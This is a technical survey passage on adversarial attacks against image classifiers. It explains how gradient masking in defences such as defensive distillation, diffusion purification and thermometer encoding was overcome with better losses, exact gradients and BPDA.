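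To express the same confidence at temperature T as at temperature 1, a network needs logits about T times as large. For example, if a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 75% at T = 100, its logits differ by 100 × ln 3, or about 110. At temperature 1, that difference reduces the gradient to zero. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also considers T = 100 and notes that the other classes' probabilities round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

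Carlini and Wagner explain that if adversarial examples sat in blind spots left by overfitting, training on softer labels might remove them. This rationale for the defence did not involve rounding. If adversarial examples instead come from the nearly linear behaviour of networks, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, there is little reason to expect distillation to help. Yet in reported results, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

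Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, undid most of this with a small repair to a standard attack on handwritten digits. They shrank the inputs to the softmax (the logits) and made two other minor changes. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), they divided the logits by T before computing the gradient, which reverses the inflation. The repaired attack produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reported that even simpler and older attacks could get past the defence.

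### Losses that keep their gradient

Dividing by T requires the attacker to know or guess a suitable T. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published shortly afterwards avoids the question by leaving out the softmax. Its loss is the difference between two logits, and the gradient of that difference is

$$\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y,$$

with no factor that depends on confidence. On the two-input classifier with logits 200 times too large, it equals $(-400, 600)$, so its signs are $(-1, +1)$ and PGD takes the same two steps to the corner as it did on the original. With losses of this kind, their attacks succeeded on distilled and undistilled networks alike 100% of the time.

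The value of a logit difference still depends on the scale of the logits. That matters in an attack that weighs the loss against something else, as Carlini and Wagner's does: if the logits grow by a factor of 100, the constant $c$ has to shrink by the same factor to keep the balance. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio loss removes this dependence. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)} \ge \dots$, it is

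$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator is the margin. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant to every logit changes neither, so the ratio stays the same in both cases. For example, if the logits are 12, 9 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −3/10. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −300/1000, which is the same value, whereas the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.049 to zero. The ratio lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and turns positive when the model is wrong. It needs a third logit, so it is undefined for a classifier with two classes.

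Another fix is to minimize the cross-entropy loss for a wrong class $t$ instead of maximizing it for the true class $y$. The gradient with respect to the logits is then $p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = t]$. When the model is confident in $y$, $p_t$ is close to 0 and $p_y$ is close to 1, so the two main terms are about −1 for $t$ and +1 for $y$. These terms don't shrink as the margin grows, and a step against this gradient goes in almost the same direction as a step that raises the logit of $t$ relative to that of $y$. The attacker can still count any wrong label as a success.

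### Ordinary networks saturate too

Few people now train at the high temperature used in distillation, but Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found the same fault in networks that had no defence. Large weights produce large logits, and ordinary training without regularisation does not keep the weights small. On a small CIFAR-10 network, many of the images on which the fast gradient sign method failed had a loss below $10^{-8}$.

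They tried dividing the logits by a constant and targeting various wrong classes. For white-box attacks, targeting the second most likely class generally worked best. The table shows accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, before and after they reran the attack in this form on the images the model still classified correctly after the original attack.

| Data and network | Single step | Single step, repaired | PGD | PGD, repaired |
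|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 19.50% | 10.79% | 2.55% | 1.68% |
| CIFAR-10, small network with batch normalisation | 28.66% | 9.93% | 6.26% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 21.90% | 11.34% | 0.02% | 0% |
| House numbers, wide residual network | 49.74% | 45.46% | 4.06% | 3.73% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-11 | 11.32% | 7.44% | 7.94% | 4.10% |
| Tiny ImageNet, wide residual network | 19.78% | 3.36% | 2.02% | 0.40% |

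Vanishing gradients weakened the single-step attack most. It computes the gradient only once, at the original image, where the model is usually most confident, while PGD starts at a random point and can move to one where the gradient hasn't vanished. Some of the single-step attack's gain from the repair also comes from having a second try. The PGD comparison is fair because Lee and Chandrakasan gave the unrepaired attack equally many random starts.

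None of these networks was robust under any version of PGD, so the error would not have led anyone to announce a defence, but it could distort comparisons between networks. Before the repair, batch normalisation appeared to raise the small network's accuracy under PGD from 2.55% to 6.26%. After the repair, the small network was less accurate with batch normalisation than without it. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also changed the size of the error. On the small network, the repair lowered single-step accuracy by 4.48 points with weight decay and by 8.71 points without. A study of regularisation that used the plain attack would therefore have mixed the real effect of regularisation with its effect on the numerical error.

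### Why a long computation loses the gradient

Changing the loss does not help when the gradient disappears before it reaches the image. Many defences purify the image, that is, they try to remove any adversarial change before the classifier runs, and they often do it in many small steps $x \to x_1 \to x_2 \to \dots \to x_T$. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input is

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_T^{\top}\, \nabla_{x_T} L,$$

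where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of step $k$, the matrix of derivatives of the step's outputs with respect to its inputs.

If each step shrinks a small change by 10%, a hundred steps leave $0.9^{100}$ of it, or about 0.00003, and after a thousand steps the product is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. Growth of 10% per step multiplies the change by nearly 14,000 after a hundred steps and exceeds the largest such number after a thousand. Taking the sign of the gradient doesn't make the attack work, because real Jacobians shrink some directions and stretch others, and a few strongly stretched directions dominate the product.

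A purifier is supposed to shrink small changes to an image. One that mapped every permitted version of an image to the same clean image would have a gradient of zero and would also be robust. But a gradient only describes how the output changes very close to a point, so it can be tiny there even when the label changes elsewhere in the permitted range.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, was one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018. It is based on the idea that adversarial examples are improbable images. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that models how probable an image is, to guide a greedy search for a highly probable image within the perturbation budget around the input. The classifier receives only the resulting image. Song and colleagues claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, against perturbations of up to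 0.031. They dismissed attacks that differentiate through the whole pipeline, because these would need a lot of computation and the gradient would vanish in the unrolled search.

Athalye and colleagues avoided computing that gradient by using the real purifier on the forward pass and BPDA's smooth approximation on the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 9%. They also found that combining PixelDefend with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

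Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator $G$ trained to turn random vectors $z$ into realistic handwritten digits, which serve as the possible clean images. To classify an input, the defence runs gradient descent from several random starts to search for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to the input, then classifies that image. Samangouei and colleagues attacked their own defence by differentiating through all the descent steps. Even with no limit on the ℓ2 size of the change, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the weakest version only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. An attacker with no limit can replace the digit with a different one, so success rates this low were a sign of a broken gradient.

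Athalye and colleagues proposed a way around such loops, called reparameterisation. Write the defended classifier as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the purification loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves alone,

$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \text{ for all } z,$$

and then searches over $z$ instead of $x$. For images of this form the loop drops out of the formula, and the attacker differentiates $f(h(z))$, which passes through $h$ only once. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of $h$ is the generator itself, so the attack minimises

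$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the classifier errs. The first term keeps the generated digit close to the original. With 50,000 descent steps per image, which took under a minute, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples for every digit. The average change was 1.46 times the size needed to fool the undefended classifier.

These examples defeated an idealised Defense-GAN that always finds the closest generated image, but not the real defense. Its descent is imperfect, so it often returns a different image when given one that the generator can produce exactly, and the condition $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ fails. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time and left 55% accuracy. This is the one partial break among the seven they count. The 55% is a weak basis for trust in Defense-GAN, because the stronger attack failed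 due to an inaccuracy in the projection that nobody had designed as protection.

### Diffusion-based purification

Later defences applied the same idea with better generators. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds a moderate amount of random noise to the input, meant to mask the adversarial change. It then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images a little at a time. On CIFAR-10 this takes 100 denoising steps. A related defence by Hill and colleagues uses an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, and makes 1,500 small random changes to the image towards better scores.

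Vanishing gradients turned out to be a smaller obstacle here than memory. To differentiate through a computation, software normally stores every intermediate result inside the network, for every step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, ran out of graphics memory after 150 steps of the energy-based defence. Evaluators therefore used approximations:

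- Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards instead of storing the steps. The solution is only approximate.
- Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked a surrogate with denoising steps five times as long, which is short enough to differentiate directly, and then tested the images on the real defence.
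- Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, computed the gradient one segment at a time and added a loss at intermediate denoising steps.
- Others used BPDA and treated the whole purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) still does so, citing the time and memory that exact gradients need.

BPDA works poorly against diffusion purifiers. Du and colleagues measured 86.08% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA and 41.76% under exact gradients, with the same images and budget. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that several diffusion purifiers left images farther from the clean image than the attacked input had been. This may explain BPDA's poor results, because its stand-in assumes that the purifier leaves the image unchanged. *Keep It Real* (2025) tried training a separate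 network to imitate a diffusion purifier, without success, and suggests that the imitation may have missed the large random variation in the purifier's output. The full gradient did work against a weaker purifier with nine steps, but that attack took two days on two A100 processors.

### Exact gradients, and how they went wrong

Checkpointing reduces the memory needed to compute exact gradients. The software stores only the image after each denoising step. During the backward pass, it reruns one step at a time from the stored image, computes that step's derivative, multiplies it into the gradient and discards the step's intermediate values. Du and colleagues found that checkpointing kept memory use constant as the number of steps grew, but doubled the running time.

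That procedure is exact only if the rerun repeats the original computation. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, inspected the earlier implementations and found faults in all of them. Several are the kind of thing that no one would notice from the results:

- A widely used solver stores the current time in a different number format from the surrounding code. Rounding differences add up, so the rerun evaluates the denoiser at slightly wrong times. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's usual settings, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself.
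- Some purifiers steer each denoising step with a comparison to the original input, called guidance. This gives the input a second route to the output, and the earlier code ignored it. For one such purifier, GDMP, the error reached more than 10,000 times the size of the true gradient.
- Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, used a version of Lee and Kim's surrogate, but their code combined long steps on the way back with images from short steps on the way out. The error was again about as large as the gradient.

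Restoring the gradients through guidance caused the largest drop in accuracy. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores guidance gets no gradient with respect to the input. Guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which the software omits by default. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the missing derivatives restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% when the classifier took a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a failure.

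Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, describe a similar fault in CLIPure, which purifies by running gradient descent on a measure of how unnatural the image is. Each step of such a purifier, and its Jacobian, have the form

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta \nabla R(x_k), \qquad J_k = I - \eta \nabla^2 R(x_k),$$

where $R$ is the measure, $\eta$ the step size and $\nabla^2 R$ the matrix of second derivatives. By default, PyTorch, the standard software, treats $\nabla R(x_k)$ as a constant in later differentiation. The second-derivative term then disappears, each $J_k$ becomes the identity matrix, and the attacker differentiates as though the purifier had done nothing. The designers had reported 91.1% and 88.0% for two versions of CLIPure. One changed setting in the code brought both to 0.0%.

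### What remained of DiffPure

DiffPure's accuracy fell less, and the size of the drop depends heavily on how the evaluator counts correct classifications across runs. The purifier adds random noise, so the same image can be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Gradient | When an image counts as correct | Accuracy left |
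|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method, original evaluation | One purified copy is right | 70.64% |
| Exact in principle, code by Liu and colleagues | One purified copy is right | 62.11% |
| Surrogate, Lee and Kim | One purified copy is right | 48.28% |
| Exact, Kassis and colleagues | One purified copy is right | 48.05% |
| Exact, Du and colleagues | The average over 50 copies is right | 42.75% |
| Exact, Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | Most of 10 copies are right | 39.45% |
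| Exact, Kassis and colleagues, larger classifier | All 10 copies are right at every attack step | 17.19% |

Better gradients explain the drop in robust accuracy from 70.64% to about 48%, which Lee and Kim's surrogate had already achieved in 2023. Kassis and colleagues needed only 10 attack steps to reach 48.05% with the exact gradient, but the surrogate was hardly worse. The difference was clearer under the majority vote, where accuracy fell to 39.45% with the exact gradient and 43.75% with the surrogate, a difference of 11 of the 256 test images.

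The last row is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues introduced this way of counting to model an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, for instance to a login system that blocks further attempts after ten. This threat model is reasonable, but it also counts random errors as successful attacks. If random purification causes a certain image to be misclassified 5% of the time, the probability that at least one of ten copies fails is 40%, and the attack gets a new set of copies at every step. Kassis and colleagues measured the 89.06% accuracy on clean images with a single copy, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

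Du and colleagues argue that stopping at the first misclassified copy overstates an attack's success. They saved the final attacked images and retested each on 50 new copies. In this test, DiffPure's accuracy on the images from *DiffAttack* was 61.57%, compared with 46.88% in the original paper. Their own 42.75% is close to the 39.45% under the majority vote, although the classifiers and test images differ. DiffPure's robustness at this budget seems to be at most about 40%.

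The energy-based defence did much worse. Du and colleagues retrained the model with a smoother activation function and measured 6.08% with exact gradients, compared with 49.80% under BPDA on the same retrained model. Hill and colleagues had reported 54.90% under BPDA, but that figure is for the original network and is not directly comparable with the 6.08%.

A long computation does not necessarily make gradients vanish. In these results, an exact gradient through 100 denoising steps, or 1,500 moves, was good enough to attack with. This is probably because each step changes the image only slightly, so the step's Jacobian stays close to the identity matrix and the product of the Jacobians does not shrink towards zero. Kassis and colleagues conclude more broadly that the denoiser is itself a neural network that makes errors, and that an attack with correct gradients steers it into producing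 an image of the wrong class.

### The defenders' replies

Designers of purifiers now largely accept that the early evaluations were too weak, but they disagree about what follows. Wesego and Rooshenas, who documented the collapse of CLIPure's robustness, argue that this does not mean purification by optimisation fails in general. They propose a purifier that combines denoised versions of the image at several noise levels. Under their main attack, its two-level version keeps 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, far more than DiffPure.

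That attack uses a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. Under an attack on the full loop, the figure fell to 71.09%. A variant that also uses a learned model of adversarial noise scored 87.50% under the full-loop attack, slightly above its 86.91% under the approximation. An older purifier in the same comparison rose from 64.96% under the main attack to 74.22% under the supposedly stricter full-loop attack. These increases could partly reflect chance or differences in set-up, since the full-loop test used only 128 images, but the full-loop attack also may not have been working at full strength.

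Wesego and Rooshenas's purifier also treats its target image as a constant during each update, so the attacker's gradient omits the denoiser's derivative. To test whether this was breaking the gradient, they removed the feature, and accuracy fell only from 88.57% to 87.13% for the three-level version. But they used the one-step attack for this check, so it cannot show how accurate the purifier would be against an attack that uses the complete gradient.

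Kassis and colleagues offer a partial defence, which classifies many purified copies and takes the majority label. Using 128 copies instead of 10 raised DiffPure's accuracy under their standard attack from 39.45% to 47.72%. They then reduced this version's accuracy to about 3% with smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. The attack limits perceived difference but may exceed the ℓ∞ budget, so the result shows a real weakness but doesn't refute a claim about robustness within 8/255. Wesego and Rooshenas report 90.10% accuracy under the same kind of attack for the variant with the learned noise model, from three trials on 64 images.

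Evaluation practice remains uneven in 2026. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) evaluates its purifier with exact gradients and 200 PGD steps. *NADD* (2026) rejects the adjoint method but calls the surrogate the most precise approximation available. That claim is fairly accurate for DiffPure but less so for guided purifiers. GDMP's measured robustness was 24.53% under the surrogate and 19.53% under Kassis and colleagues' exact gradient. *PurSAMERE* (2026) fixes the purifier's random numbers and reveals them all to the attacker, which removes the problem of randomness, but its white-box attacks still rely on BPDA. Computing time explains much of this unevenness. According to Du and colleagues, a single 100-step attack run on such a purifier can take several days.

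## How can a model be attacked when part of it has no derivative?

The exact gradient of a purifier is hard to compute but worth having. For some other components, the exact gradient is easy to compute and worthless, because it is zero. Rounding is the simplest example. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write rounding to $k$ evenly spaced levels, for a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1, as

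$$g(x) = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}.$$

The graph of this function is a staircase. Its derivative is zero on every step and undefined at the edges between steps. By the chain rule, the gradient at the pixel is this derivative times the gradient from the rest of the network. The gradient at the pixel is therefore zero too, however sensitive the rest of the network is. The label still depends on the pixel, because a value that crosses an edge jumps to the next level.

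Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a fixed number of levels, such as 8 levels for 3 bits. JPEG compression converts each 8-by-8 block of pixels into frequency components and rounds those. Some defences replace each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones that changes only when the value passes a threshold. PGD gets no useful gradient through any of these operations, so it cannot update the image.

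### Borrowing a derivative

BPDA, the method that Athalye and colleagues introduced for such components, uses the real component to compute the output and the derivative of a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient. The simplest case is a preprocessor $g$ that changes the image only slightly, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The identity function can then serve as the stand-in. Its derivative is 1, which gives

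$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker runs the preprocessor, computes the gradient of the classifier alone at the processed image, and uses that gradient to change the unprocessed image. Bengio, Léonard and Courville described the same method in 2013 for training networks with random units, and called it the straight-through estimator. This method takes one line of code in *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a software library of attacks.

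In the general case, the troublesome component is layer $i$ of a network with $n$ layers, and the attacker chooses any differentiable function $s$ that resembles it. With $J_k$ as the Jacobian of layer $k$, the approximate gradient is

$$\nabla_x L \approx J_1^{\top} \cdots J_{i-1}^{\top}\; J_s^{\top}\; J_{i+1}^{\top} \cdots J_n^{\top}\, \nabla L.$$

Only $J_s$ comes from the substitute function. The attacker evaluates every matrix at the values that the real network produced on the forward pass. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual, but Athalye and colleagues found that the errors did little harm over many steps as long as the substitute was similar to the function it replaced.

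Suppose an image has a single pixel with value 0.44, which the attacker can change by at most 0.03. The preprocessor rounds the pixel to the nearest 0.1, and the classifier changes its answer when the rounded value $u$ exceeds 0.45. The pixel rounds to 0.4, so the margin, $0.45 - u$, is 0.05 and the answer is right. The true gradient of the margin with respect to the pixel is zero, because a small change to the pixel doesn't change $u$. BPDA instead uses the slope of the margin with respect to $u$, which is −1, so the attacker raises the pixel. At 0.47 it rounds to 0.5, the margin is −0.05 and the answer is wrong.

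With steps of 0.004, the rounded value would stay at 0.4 for two steps and the loss would not change. The borrowed slope would still point upwards, and the third step, to 0.452, would cross the edge. BPDA also works on the two-input classifier whose rounding had left PGD stuck at its starting point. The attack again reaches the corner $(0.5, 0.5)$ in two steps.

### Why the forward pass keeps the real component

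Athalye and colleagues tried using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, which amounts to attacking a smooth copy of the model. This was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defence described below.

An attack on a copy of the model without rounding can fail on the real model, as a variant of the pixel example shows. Suppose the pixel starts at 0.41, the budget is 0.05, and the class changes above 0.42. On the copy, the attack succeeds at 0.43 and stops, but the real model rounds 0.43 back to 0.4 and gives the right answer. BPDA computes the real model's output, which is still correct at 0.43, so it continues to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5 and changes the class.

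### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, proposed the best-known defence of this kind. Their aim was to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. With $l$ levels, a pixel value $x$ becomes a string of $l$ bits:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

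With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradient ascent cannot run on such inputs, so Buckman and colleagues built an attack for discrete encodings, called logit-space projected gradient ascent. They also used seven steps of this attack for adversarial training. They claimed that they raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

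Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding on the backward pass with

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big).$$

For 0.66, the entries are 0.56, 0.46 and so on down to 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding every entry up gives the true encoding. (Their paper has rounding down at this point, evidently a slip, since that would produce only zeros.) The stand-in has slope 1 at each threshold that the pixel has passed and slope 0 at the others, so the gradient becomes

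$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \sum_{k \,:\, x > k/l} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}.$$

This is a crude approximation. It leaves out the threshold just above the pixel, which is the first one that an increase would cross. It was good enough, though, as the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 show:

| Model | Defenders' discrete attack | Transfer attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
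| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | not given | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 67% | 30% |

Even at half the budget, BPDA reduced the first model's accuracy to 1%. The second model did worse than a model with ordinary adversarial training and no encoding, which kept about 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues attribute the second model's result to the attack used in its training, which was too weak to make the network robust to stronger ones.

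Before anyone had tried BPDA, Buckman and colleagues attacked the second model with examples computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network, and its accuracy fell to 67%. The white-box attack should have been stronger but had left accuracy at 80%, so it was missing adversarial examples.

### Transforming the input

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested five ways of altering an ImageNet photograph before classifying it:

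- cropping and rescaling, with the predictions averaged over 30 random crops
- reducing the colour depth to 3 bits
- JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100
- total variation minimisation, which drops about half the pixels at random and rebuilds the smoothest image consistent with the rest
- image quilting, which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs, taken from a database of a million

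Guo and colleagues reported that their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who had the network's weights, and 90% by someone who did not. Neither attacker knew about the image transformation. The attacks ran on a copy of the model without it, and the researchers transformed the finished images afterwards.

They argued that a median filter would be a weak defence because an attacker can differentiate through it, so a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and random. They expected such a transformation to make attacks difficult even for someone who knew it, but they did not test it against an informed attacker.

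Athalye and colleagues attacked colour-depth reduction and JPEG compression by replacing each with the identity function when computing gradients. For total variation minimisation and quilting, they also averaged the gradient over random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). For cropping, averaging alone was enough. The strongest defences had kept over 60% accuracy against changes whose Euclidean length was 1% of the image's. The new attack reduced this to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. Athalye and colleagues concede that quilting might hold up better against an attacker who did not know exactly how it worked.

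Guo and colleagues' results also support the idea behind the identity stand-in. When the attacker had the weights of a network trained on transformed images, colour-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak defences even though the attack ignored them. Both leave an image nearly unchanged, so an attack computed on the network alone mostly still works when they are applied. Quilting changes the image much more, and ignoring it weakened the attack far more.

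### When rounding does protect

A zero gradient does not prove that a model is vulnerable. In the pixel example, a value of 0.40 with a budget of 0.03 can only move between 0.37 and 0.43. All of these values round to 0.4, so no attack can change the output, although BPDA returns an upward slope. At 0.44, rounding helps the attacker by turning a change of 0.03 into a jump of 0.1.

What matters is therefore how many pixels lie near an edge. Chen and colleagues tested this with a smoother stand-in than the identity. For levels $c_1, \dots, c_k$ it is

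$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_t c_t\, e^{-\alpha |x - c_t|}}{\sum_t e^{-\alpha |x - c_t|}},$$

a weighted average in which the nearest level counts most. As α grows, this approaches true rounding, which makes it a better copy but a worse source of gradients. With two levels, 0 and 1, the slope at $x = 0.1$ is about 0.007 when α = 10, which is small but has the right sign. When α = 1,000, it is too small for a 32-bit number and rounds to zero, so the attack is back where it began.

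On handwritten digits, rounding every pixel to black or white gave a substantial gain in robustness that held up under the attack, and Chen and colleagues could prove some of it. Most pixels in these images are almost black or almost white, so changing them by up to 0.3 does not move them past the midpoint. Rounding brought no substantial improvement on CIFAR-10, traffic signs or ImageNet, because the colours in such photographs are spread over the whole range. Rounding to a few widely spaced levels destroys detail that the classifier needs, and rounding to many closely spaced levels leaves a lot of pixels close enough to a rounding threshold for the attack to push them across it. Choosing the levels to suit the dataset did not solve the problem.

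### Broken derivatives by accident

Some defences lose their gradient through an oversight in the implementation. Verma and Swami's error-correcting-code defence trains several networks, each of which predicts one bit of a codeword for the class. The system then chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted bits. Since the codewords differ in several bits, an attacker should have to fool several networks. All the components are differentiable. The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

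Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, became suspicious because the defence still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, with which an attacker can turn every image plain grey. In the code, each network's output passed through a sigmoid function (which maps any number to between 0 and 1), a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. Part of this chain amounts to computing

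$$y \mapsto \log(\exp(y)),$$

which changes nothing on paper. Its derivative is $\exp(y)$ times $1/\exp(y)$, or exactly 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, $\exp(-110)$ rounds to zero, and the derivative becomes zero times infinity, which has no value. The sigmoid adds a second fault: like the softmax, it rounds to exactly 1 for large inputs, and its computed slope is then zero.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and the logarithm and attacked the difference between logits, which brought accuracy below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they targeted each wrong class in turn, from five random starts, and counted the attack as successful if it fooled the model at any point. They didn't need a stand-in because they could delete the faulty operations without changing what the model computes.

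Sabre is a preprocessing defence that a leading security conference accepted in 2024. Its designers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a budget of 8/255. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) found, among other problems, that the evaluation had applied BPDA to the preprocessor even though it was differentiable. This replaced a useful gradient with the identity function's, which was much worse for the attack. Without BPDA, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

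The designers then added a rounding step, written so as to have a derivative. The function was supposed to subtract the fractional part of a number, but it subtracted slightly too much. Its output was in effect

$$\operatorname{round}(x) - c\,x$$

for a small positive constant $c$, so its slope was $-c$ almost everywhere. However small, a negative slope sends PGD away from the adversarial examples. This time BPDA was the right tool. With rounding to one decimal place, the attack succeeded on every image. When the defence rounded digits to black or white, it succeeded on only 21%, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that such rounding really does help on digits.

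A third version rounded to eight levels and provided no derivative for the rounding. PGD made no progress, so the defence appeared to be 90% accurate. Carlini switched the rounding off during the attack and back on for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%. This is equivalent to replacing the rounding with the identity in both the forward and backward passes, an approach that had worked badly on PixelDefend. It can be enough when the component barely changes its input, as long as the final test uses the real model.

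### How good must the stand-in be?

The assumption $g(x) \approx x$ fails for diffusion purifiers, against which BPDA worked poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also classifies BPDA with an identity stand-in as ineffective against them.

A poorly matched stand-in does not always matter. ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, drops random pixels and fills the gaps by matrix estimation. The original evaluation used the identity as the stand-in for the whole procedure. Tramèr and colleagues repeated this attack, which left 35% accuracy, and then averaged each gradient over 40 random masks, which left 15%. They later discovered that one version of the matrix estimation barely filled the gaps, so its output resembled the masked image rather than the original. They corrected the attack by differentiating through the mask and using the stand-in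 only for the estimation step, but the corrected attack performed slightly worse. Failing to average over the randomness had weakened the original evaluation far more than the inaccurate stand-in had.

Errors can also build up when many non-differentiable steps follow one another. As a rough illustration, suppose each stand-in has a 10% chance of getting the sign of a pixel's slope wrong, independently of the others. After $N$ steps, the sign of the product is right with probability

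$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + 0.8^N\big),$$

which is 90% for one step, 63% for six and barely better than a coin toss for twenty. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) describes a defence built on such a chain. It first runs a PGD-like attack of its own on the input and then classifies the result. Each step contains a sign function and a projection, neither of which has a usable derivative. The paper reports that BPDA with smooth replacements for both can break the defence when the chain is short, but not when it has more than five steps. This is good evidence that BPDA stops working there, but not that the defence is robust.

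BPDA also leaves the jumps in the forward pass unchanged. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) treats this as a separate problem in its own model, which makes hard choices on the forward pass and uses soft ones for the gradient. The soft gradient matches the hard function poorly, and even a better match would be smooth where the real output jumps. The paper therefore adds attacks on softened copies of the model and reports the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves. The k-winners-take-all activation function is designed to create jumps throughout a network, and its designers argued that BPDA could not work on it.

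An attack that uses a suitable substitute for the missing derivative can still be weak if its other parts are poorly chosen. EMPIR, a defence by Sen and colleagues, takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which use only 2- to 4-bit numbers. Its code already contained a BPDA-style gradient, and its designers reported 13.5% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the vote with the average of the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD. This reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the original budget.

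Evaluations still routinely use BPDA. *QCLR* (2026), a defence for systems that recognise human actions from skeleton movement, rounds internal values and uses straight-through gradients in its evaluation. Its PGD attack takes 300 steps that together could cover four times the perturbation budget, so it can move far enough. The paper also uses Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio loss and credits it with getting around obfuscated gradients. That loss restores gradients that vanish because the model is overconfident, but it cannot fix the zero derivative of rounding, so this attack too depends on how well the straight-through gradient approximates the rounding step.

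### Doing without the derivative

An attacker who cannot find a good stand-in can measure the slope instead. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an ordinary network that rounds its logits very finely. The rounding makes the gradient zero, but comparing the logits at two nearby inputs still shows which way they change, provided the inputs are far enough apart for the rounded values to differ. In the first pixel example, the margin is 0.05 at 0.41 and −0.05 at 0.47, which gives a slope of about −1.7. The margin is the same at 0.435 and 0.445, so comparing those inputs gives a slope of zero.

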